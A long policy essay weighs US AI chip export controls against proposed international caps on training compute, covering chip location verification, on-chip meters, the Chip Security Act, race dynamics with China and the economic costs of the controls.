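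Existing regulatory proposals include figures such as 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. A cluster of that size, about 100,000 H100s, could finish a run of 10^25 operations in 28 hours at full rated speed. Capping clusters at that size would do almost nothing to enforce the limit on training, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters or measure what the chips do.

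Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and only parties may own chips that could, without supervision, lead to it. In Barnett's summary, states would ban training above a threshold, move all but small clusters into monitored data centers, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes models more efficient or lets people train them across scattered sites. People could keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

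The drafters deliberately went further than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by requiring parties to help with reasonable measures to stop a non-member from building superintelligence, or at least not to obstruct them. They argue that the world could not survive even one failure, including an accidental one. This requirement makes the treaty harder to sign, because a government that joined would be accepting in advance that others may act against countries outside it.

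Belfield proposes enforcing the rules by withholding chips. Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material to a state unless inspectors have found that it follows the safeguards. Belfield would apply the same rule to chips, with a new International AI Agency setting the safeguards. He expects this to be a strong threat because chips go out of date within a few years, so a company that can't buy new ones soon falls behind.

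That is convincing as long as the most advanced AI keeps improving. Under a cap, though, nobody else is pulling ahead, and old chips still work as well as they ever did. A country with 10,000 stockpiled H100s could exceed a cap of 10^25 operations in under 12 days without receiving another chip. A treaty would therefore need some way to control chips that companies have already sold, either through inspectors or through the hardware.

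### Checking where a chip is

GPS would not work well for tracking chips, because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Most proposals time a message instead. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

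maximum distance = (reply time × speed of light) / 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets the reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal traveled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there. Each server's measurement places the chip within a disk on the map, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains, and with several servers the chip must be where the disks overlap.

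Real signals take longer than this because they move more slowly in glass fiber and rarely follow a straight line, so the disks are larger than necessary but still contain the chip. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so a prompt answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow one might mean only that the network is busy.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, a figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. That would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

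Early estimates made the system look very cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that it would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimated that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world with good accuracy, and that Nvidia would only need to update the software built into its chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, was more cautious. It projected a feasible but "non-trivial" cost and said the method's shortcomings had received too little attention. It still recommended the method, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

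One weak point is that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key, according to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026). A computer in Singapore could then use the key to respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The proposed remedy is to identify each chip by small physical differences, which are harder to copy. This method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in the paper's small experiments, but a government-backed smuggler would be a harder test.

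### Controlling what a chip does

A location check can't show whether a chip in Frankfurt is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Ansari describes a design for an on-chip meter in which thousands of tiny security circuits each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and people can access them through the chip's built-in software.

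A more ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A second processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out. It could prove to an outsider that the chip had not taken part in a run above the cap, or block the chip from joining one. The guarantee is "flexible" because governments could update the rules without replacing the chip.

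China would trust such a processor only if it were confident that American engineers had not hidden a back door in it, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their study of flexHEGs, recall long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that if rival blocs couldn't agree on one design, every chip could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself whenever their outputs differed. A back door in one would then be useless without a matching one in the other. Both sides would also watch the factories and take apart a small random sample of finished devices.

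Most of the technology that a treaty would depend on doesn't exist yet:

| Mechanism | What it would do | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Show how much compute a customer used | In use, but each provider sees only its own customers |
| Programs that recognize AI training | Separate training from other work | Work with cooperative providers |
| Location by signal delay | Show that a chip is within some distance of a server | Prototypes on H100s, according to the CAIS Action Fund |
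| On-chip meter | Count the operations that a chip performs | No working prototype |
| FlexHEG | Prove or enforce compliance with a rule | Design |

The CAIS Action Fund is an advocacy group that campaigns for location checks, so its assurance about prototypes comes from an interested party. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to be in enough chips. If chip makers started at the beginning of 2027, enough chips would have meters in 2032 at the earliest, after the period from 2026 to 2030 that Amodei considers decisive.

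### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to write the requirement. Any covered chip sent abroad would then need a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to check whether someone had illegally diverted it.

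The mechanism could be a signal-delay check, but the department could also settle for periodic visits to the buyer's site. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it could also accept the company's own attestation. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide the evidence. The objection is a good one, so the law's value depends heavily on which option the department chooses.

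The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the attached bill looked likely to become law.

Nvidia's trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software already covers more than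 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It sends data from the customer's servers to Nvidia and can also confirm the identity of newer chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not give a start date or explain exactly how locations would be checked.

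The act would cover part of the first step toward a future treaty, which is finding the chips. It applies only to chips that leave the United States, and Barnett says most AI chips are in American data centers. Only American officials would learn where the exported chips are, but a shared limit would require other governments to see where American chips are.

### Why the opportunity may not last

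Barnett lists 15 developments that could make limits on AI harder or impossible, and he considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. Three involve dangerous models: someone trains one, someone releases one, or one starts running without human help. The other two are more efficient algorithms and entirely new methods that need much less compute.

He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the low end, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1/27 as many in three years, so 1,000 H100s could train it in about six weeks. At the high end, a single H100 could by then train it in less than six days. Even at the low end, any fixed cap would be obsolete within a few years, which is why the MIRI treaty restricts research as well as chips.

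Smuggling is hard to undo because smuggled chips leave no sales records that inspectors could follow later. Governments that expect a treaty might also stockpile chips before it takes effect. Barnett therefore wants stricter export enforcement, always-on location checks in the next generation of chips, and controls that keep chip-making equipment away from countries unlikely to accept inspections.

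Once a dangerous model exists, chip controls help much less, since a few chips are enough to run it. Its weights might fit in about a terabyte, roughly the size of the biggest open-weight models, and normal training leaves copies on many machines. A government could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so. Barnett concludes that governments must act before anyone trains such a model, although he admits that nobody can predict when that will be or how many untracked chips are too many. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also means that the deadline could be two years away or could already have passed.

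Barnett would also like small buyers to rent chips in a few large data centers rather than own them. This could conflict with the aim of holding China back. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers data centers that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Someone who wants to keep China behind will see a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia as a gap in the controls, while someone who wants a treaty would much rather have those chips in Malaysia, where inspectors might monitor them, than in an undeclared building in China.

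### Whether one rival's controls can become a shared system

A system that the United States runs against China may be a poor basis for one that both countries would have to trust. In July 2025, China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and a remote off switch, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Whether or not the claims were true, Beijing had begun to treat such features as a threat. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing wants them to, and that Washington has already changed course several times.

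Belfield replies that under the Secure Chips Agreement, any country that met the safeguards could buy advanced chips, including China and others that the current rules bar from buying them. But he thinks the International AI Agency would probably start without China, because of Chinese anger at the controls and Western fears of espionage. He also concedes that countries such as the United Arab Emirates might resent a division between countries allowed to have the best chips and those that are not, as critics of the NPT resent its division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

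Barnett is encouraged by the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties are good evidence that enemies can inspect one another, but weaker evidence that one can control the other's supply, since each side had built its own weapons and neither depended on the other for uranium.

Withholding chips could discipline China, or a small country that hosted reckless developers, but it would hardly work against the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could in theory cut off American companies, but they are American allies and unlikely to try. Washington would instead have to restrain its own developers by law and let foreign inspectors check that they comply.

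If Chinese leaders don't believe this will happen, they have strong reason to build their own chip industry, and each factory they complete makes it harder to enforce limits through the supply chain. The controls would therefore be most useful for a treaty if the United States offered to accept the same cap while China still needed foreign chips. Neither the export rules nor the Chip Security Act limits how large a model an American company may train at home.

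## The case that controls make the race more dangerous

A government that withholds chips from its rival but sets no limit on its own developers looks to that rival as if it is trying to win the AI race. Some researchers who fear an AI catastrophe think the race itself is the greatest danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States could lose such a race, that the two countries could go to war over it, or that both could lose control of the AI they build.

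Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that faster development makes artificial general intelligence (AGI) harder to control. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. Much safety research also consists of tests that tell a developer when to stop, and these are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

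On this view, export controls could raise the risk by persuading Beijing to race, by giving American politicians an excuse to reject safety rules, or by making Chinese leaders so afraid of falling behind that they attack first.

### What critics of the race say about the controls

Many people who oppose a race do not oppose chip controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum never mention export controls. They say that a racing country tries to slow its competitors' developers and avoid slowing its own, and chip controls help slow competitors. But they count a country as racing only if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI first, so a government that kept chips from China and also restrained American developers might not count. They also suggest economic sanctions as a way to enforce a future agreement.

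Rendall and colleagues mention the controls once, as evidence that Washington has not consistently raced, since it has repeatedly loosened them. That implies that tight controls would be a sign of racing, but they do not recommend lifting the controls.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks that controls do little to preserve a lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he writes that Chinese firms responded by stockpiling chips, finding ways to use cloud computing, and speeding up their own research. But he is mainly arguing against deregulation. He also treats export controls as one of the tools for keeping AI from helping people make biological weapons, and complains that they stop working when states compete to loosen their standards.

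Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has called the AI race "the most dangerous fiction". He and three co-authors later studied how the technology industry used the idea of a race in Washington. One co-author, summarizing the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, writes that companies used the story of a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and weaker regulation. If so, the controls partly result from talk about a race. Paul Triolo, in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, also traces the controls partly to "compute governance", whose supporters, he says, gradually came to see China as its most important target.

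### Whether controls push Beijing to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice as a game in which two countries each either race or hold back. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one of the countries, first according to supporters of racing and then according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

| Outcome | Value according to supporters of racing | Value according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
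|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |

If supporters of racing are right, a country should race whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a race between the two countries is more dangerous than those supporters assume, that winning is worth less, and that cooperation would bring large benefits. By their estimates, a country does best by matching its rival, so whether it should race depends on what it expects the rival to do.

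They warn readers not to take the exact numbers seriously, but the numbers help show how a signal could matter. If Chinese leaders thought there was an even chance that the United States would hold back, holding back would be worth 2.5 to them on average and racing 2. If new chip controls convinced them that the chance was only one in four, holding back would be worth 1.25 and racing 1.5, so the controls would have started a race that neither country wanted.

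For this to happen, Chinese leaders would have to interpret the controls as a bid for dominance and do more about AI than they otherwise would. There is decent evidence for the first condition. Abiri reports that in July 2023, nine months after the first rules, China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and of maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development.

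It is much less clear that the controls made Beijing do more. A 2017 plan, published five years before BIS restricted advanced chips, set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to take the high ground in core AI technologies. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington research group that defends the controls, quotes China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, which called for breakthroughs in chip design tools and manufacturing. That plan, however, came after Washington restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019.

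Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that technology races are about politics and that China and the United States want fundamentally different world orders. If so, the two countries may have reasons to race that would remain even if Washington dropped every chip rule. This is a stronger argument against the claim that the controls created the rivalry than against the claim that they intensified it, because a country that already wanted to lead in AI can still decide to spend more. It would count against the claim that the controls intensified the rivalry if Chinese spending on AI and chips rose no faster after October 2022 than earlier plans implied, or if Beijing kept up the same effort after Washington loosened the controls.

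Lifting the controls would also give Chinese developers more chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls anger Beijing into doubling its AI budget but triple the price it pays for compute. China then gets two-thirds of the compute it would have had without them. Its leaders would be more eager to race but less able to. But the price may fall as China learns to make its own chips, and if the larger budget remains, the controls could speed up the race after slowing it at first.

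Critics of the race could accept all this and still object to controls if the United States shows no restraint itself. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety and share what it learns, even if China offers nothing in return. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization, because neither side gained from an accident in the other's arsenal. The United States could likewise share safety methods while keeping its chips from China, although China might not find this very convincing.

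### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues say that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and say nobody is racing to AGI yet. In mid-2025 they saw little government investment in the most advanced systems, researchers still moving between countries and leading companies, and many frontier models with published weights. A government would probably not let its companies publish the weights of their best models if it expected AGI to decide who rules the world.

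Abiri comes close to the opposite view, writing that Chinese leaders present AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China had to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the party's newspaper that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Abiri admits that such evidence is circumstantial, because Beijing does not debate its policies in public. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

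Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a race. Abiri's quotations are good evidence that China wants to lead in AI and to stop depending on foreign chips. They don't show that it is trying to build superintelligence before anyone else, and in the same speech Xi warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion seems better supported for 2025, but speeches and published budgets would reveal little about a secret program. This assessment would change if Beijing pooled the country's chips in one national project, stopped companies from publishing weights, and kept leading researchers from going abroad.

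The worry that export controls will provoke China into racing is strongest if Chinese leaders have not made up their minds, because a hostile signal adds very little if China is already racing as hard as it can. If China isn't racing, the usual American argument for speed is much weaker, and the United States could cause the race it fears. Even then, chips in China would still carry some risk, since a Chinese company could lose control of a dangerous model without any national plan to build one.

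### How talk of a race weakens safety rules

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. The ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI told the White House that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The AI Now Institute argues in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that arms-race rhetoric makes the big AI companies look too strategically important to fail.

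Beijing also relaxed some of its rules. Its final 2023 regulations for generative AI dropped the draft's general requirement for a license before release. Companies still had to file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and follow the party's line on content, so Abiri considers this deregulation narrower than America's.

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for a lead makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules cause serious delay, and arriving first makes a country safer. He doubts all three. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. A small gap in users' votes doesn't prove that the models were equally good at, say, hacking or virology. But a lead of a few months wouldn't be worth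 giving up safety rules for.

None of this shows that export controls weaken safety rules. People can demand export controls and looser safety rules for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". If fear of China produces both the controls and the deregulation, removing the controls will not restore the safety rules. The Trump administration loosened the chip rules and kept talking about a race.

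Controls would do harm in this way only if they made voters and legislators more convinced that the US is in a race with China, and a useful safety rule failed as a result. This could happen, because an official who defends a chip ban by calling AI decisive for national survival would find it hard to then ask American companies to slow down. But controls could also make safety laws easier to pass. Amodei's plan is to hold China back so that American legislators can no longer argue that a safety law would give it the lead. His argument is stronger if the legislators who vote for chip controls also vote for safety laws, and the critics' argument is stronger if those legislators cite China as a reason to support the controls and reject the laws.

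Graylin and Rosenwasser argue on the website Lawfare that the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do, and that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right about regulation, Congress does not need to wait for a lead over China before passing a safety law.

### Why a country that is falling behind might strike first

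Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that fears a rival's lasting dominance to begin with sabotage. Rendall and colleagues note that states with such fears have started preventive wars. Chip controls could lead to such a war only if Chinese leaders believed that advanced AI gives its owner decisive power, that the chip shortage will leave China permanently behind, and that they can stop the American projects with losses they could accept.

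Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that any country would go to war to stop a rival's AI program. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop the program, and bombing data centers in a country with nuclear weapons would be an extraordinary response to what looks like harmless commercial activity. On the other hand, the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 rather than accept a strategic threat. The danger would be greatest if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes so many advanced chips, is an obvious place for a crisis to escalate.

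This argument doesn't fit easily with the claim that China is not racing. If Chinese leaders don't believe that superintelligence is near or decisive, they have little reason to race for it and even less to start a war over it. But they could change their minds quickly, perhaps after an American breakthrough, and might then see years of chip controls as proof that Washington had understood the stakes first. So the risk that the controls lead to war may be small now and much larger later.

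China's incentive to attack also depends on how well the controls work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead in AI would allow a country to dominate others, and think it might have to be many steps ahead. They add that the lagging country could catch up by stealing model weights. Leaky controls that delay China by a few months would give it hardly any reason to attack, while controls that put it many years behind could give it a strong one. Such a long delay could also give American developers the most time to be careful.

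Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are losing ground might also be tempted to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. China might want something similar if it feared, even wrongly, that American AI could find its missile launchers and submarines before it could use them.

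Supplying China with more chips might ease those fears, but it would not make the rivalry safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that tests of those capabilities are often wrong. Two evenly matched countries could each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win.

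## The case that controls cost more than they bring

Most people in Washington who want to sell China more chips say little about a race to superintelligence or any other catastrophe. They think the controls hurt American companies and do little to hold China back. Some want to keep China dependent on American suppliers, some expect it to catch up whatever Washington does, and some object mainly to the lost revenue. The first two views are hard to reconcile, because China won't stay dependent on American chips if it can easily replace them.

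### Keeping China on American chips

The best-known advocate of dependence is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group that largely agrees with him, says he aims to keep American companies at the center of the world's chip supply chain. Sales fund research. Customers also write their code for Nvidia's software, which makes it expensive to switch to another supplier, but a ban forces them to switch.

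White House officials, including David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, have made similar arguments. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in January 2026 that selling H200s under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. The government has a smaller one, because it collects a 25 percent tariff on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia and the government are also close. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that when Huang resigned over a personal scandal in November 2026, Trump pressed the board to take him back, and it did.

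But people who don't sell chips make the argument too. Reinsch and Junusova (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, studied chip-design software and concluded that the controls push China to develop its own and so undermine American leadership. Some of their colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, disagree. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that replacing foreign chip suppliers was already official policy in Beijing before April 2018, when Washington restricted sales to the Chinese company ZTE.

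The H200 sales were a fair test of whether China would accept dependence on American chips, and it mostly refused. By November 2026, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into mainland China in large numbers. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Huang's supporters could reply that China would have kept buying if the United States had never imposed a ban, which may be true but doesn't help much now.

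If Beijing had let the chips in, 600,000 H200s running at full rated speed could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in about two days. If Washington had later learned that a Chinese developer was using them to build something dangerous, it could have refused to sell more, but the chips already in China would have kept working. China's dependence on US chips might therefore give the United States some power over what China builds in a few years, but almost none over a project already under way. Washington would also have to impose an export control to use that power, so supporters of dependence and supporters of controls disagree partly about when to cut China off. Under dependence, China would have more compute in the meantime.

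A better safety argument for selling chips would be that Chinese data centers full of new American chips might be easier to monitor than ones full of Huawei chips, if the American chips came with location checks or meters. But China would have to accept these devices, which it already distrusts.

### If the technology spreads anyway

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the controls have failed to achieve their own goals. After more than three years of restrictions, they write, the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, and several Chinese models are at or near the frontier. They also cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the traffic among its top models in 2026.

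That is good evidence that Chinese models are popular and cheap. It is much weaker evidence of how capable they are, because most customers don't need the most capable model available, and many who do can buy it directly from its developer. Graylin and Rosenwasser also suggest that the controls forced China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry. If so, the controls had a large but unwanted effect. There is separate evidence on how many chips still reach Chinese developers and how far clever engineering makes up for a shortage.

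If the technology spreads regardless of what governments do, misuse would be harder to prevent, because many developers would soon be able to build a dangerous model. Lifting the controls would not reduce their number. Governments would have to rely on defenses, such as better protection against disease and cyberattacks, and on rules for developers at home.

Graylin and Rosenwasser do want such rules. They cite China as evidence that an industry can grow under them, since more than 700 models there had gone through a filing process before release by the end of 2025. These reviews are largely about political content, so they don't show that Chinese officials would catch a model that could help make a biological weapon. Graylin and Rosenwasser would also cooperate with China where both countries face the same danger, and keep American models "open to the world". If that meant publishing the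 weights, misuse would be harder to prevent.

Chatham House would keep chip controls but add other measures. Governments would set compute thresholds for training powerful models, limit who may query a model and at what scale, and check the identity of cloud customers. The last two measures guard against misuse better than chip licenses do, because they could stop a terrorist who needs only a subscription.

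### What the controls cost

The most detailed estimate of cost comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives part of its funding from technology companies. In ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), it calculated what would happen if American companies stopped selling chips to China altogether. The calculation is simple:

- The world bought $631 billion of chips in 2024. China bought 24 percent of them, and American companies supplied 50.7 percent of what China bought, so they would lose about $77 billion a year.
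- American chip companies spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on research and development, so they would spend about $14 billion less.
- At the industry's average revenue per employee, the lost sales would eliminate more than 80,000 jobs.

ITIF says this case is hypothetical. The $77 billion includes chips for phones, cars and washing machines, nearly all of which American companies may still sell. In ITIF's mildest case, American companies lose 10 percent of their Chinese sales, which reduces their revenue by $7.7 billion and their research spending by a little over $1 billion.

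ITIF also assumed that the United States would not use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign competitors would take over the lost sales. But BIS applies that rule to nearly all advanced AI chips. Even on ITIF's assumption, Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion, less than half as much as South Korean companies. After ten years, they would have about 7 percent of the world market instead of 6. This small gain does little to support ITIF's warning that decoupling would help China close the gap, although a calculation based on past market shares could hardly show China catching up.

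Other large estimates also assume the extreme case of no chip sales to China. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimated that this would cost $83 billion a year and eliminate 124,000 jobs. BCG, a consulting firm, forecast in 2020 that a complete ban would cost American chip companies 37 percent of their revenue. Washington never imposed a complete ban, so the forecast is untested.

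According to the Internet Governance Project, Federal Reserve economists found that export controls since 2010 reduced the market value of affected American companies by about $1 billion each, or $158 billion in all. Market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so this isn't an annual loss. Most of the period also came before the AI chip rules. The economists also found that the companies' revenue fell by 8.9 percent and their employment by 7.3 percent, which is better evidence that the controls did real harm.

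The controls don't seem to have harmed research across the industry. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence that they had.

Nvidia is a poor example of a company short of research money. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, cited the $5.5 billion that Nvidia lost when Washington restricted its H20 chip, and argued that American technology companies can't stay competitive without global sales. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier. Licensed sales to China of its older Hopper chips, which include the H200, made up $2.4 billion, or about 2 percent,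 according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. By ITIF's method, losing those sales would reduce research spending by about $425 million. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the same quarter.

However, Chinese demand accounts for more than 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, because Chinese companies also rent its chips abroad. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on remote access could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 10 to 14 percent of the current annual rate. Nvidia replied that the rule would not reduce its revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If Nvidia is right, the controls cost it very little while chips are scarce, but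 will cost it more if the AI boom ends.

None of this is closely tied to catastrophic risk. If Nvidia had less money for research, better chips would come a little later, and someone who fears losing control of AI might welcome the delay. The delay would increase the danger only if careful developers lost a lead that they would have used for safety.

Strain with allies may be the most dangerous cost of the controls, and none of the dollar figures include it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip sales to about 120 countries, including Israel, India and Singapore. Singapore has since based its national model on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chatham House adds that Washington's policy changes make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan their own industries. An international limit on AI that works by withholding chips would need the help of the countries that make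 chips and chip-making equipment, and resentment could make them less willing to give it.

ITIF would remove most controls on chips but keep those on the equipment for making them, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Amodei also gives priority to equipment controls. Selling chips while withholding equipment would at least be consistent with the dependence argument, since China would find it harder to replace American chips without the equipment.

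### Whether AI is leveling off

The right policy also depends on what AI will be able to do. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could be three to five years away if models keep improving predictably with more compute, and that it would transform geopolitics. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) examine the alternatives in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in *Foreign Affairs*. Jake Sullivan was national security adviser when the Biden administration introduced the controls, so he has a personal stake in defending them, but the article doesn't assume that controls are always the right policy.

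Its authors ask whether AI is speeding toward superintelligence or leveling off, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds:

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What Sullivan and Feldman suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten chip controls as far as officials can enforce them; consider mutual restraint with Beijing |
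| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect chips, weights and talent; pace American development so that safety keeps up |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build defenses; use chip controls to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Hold back, or use a brief lead to build defenses and safeguards |
| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Keep chip controls to slow China; spread American systems elsewhere |
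| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Keep critical technology at home; concentrate on safety |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad; expect less from chip controls |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) uses this framework to defend the H200 sales. It says that progress from bigger models and more compute seems to have "hit a wall", and that future gains will come from useful applications. It concludes that if superintelligence isn't near, strict controls mainly give the Chinese market to Chinese chip makers.

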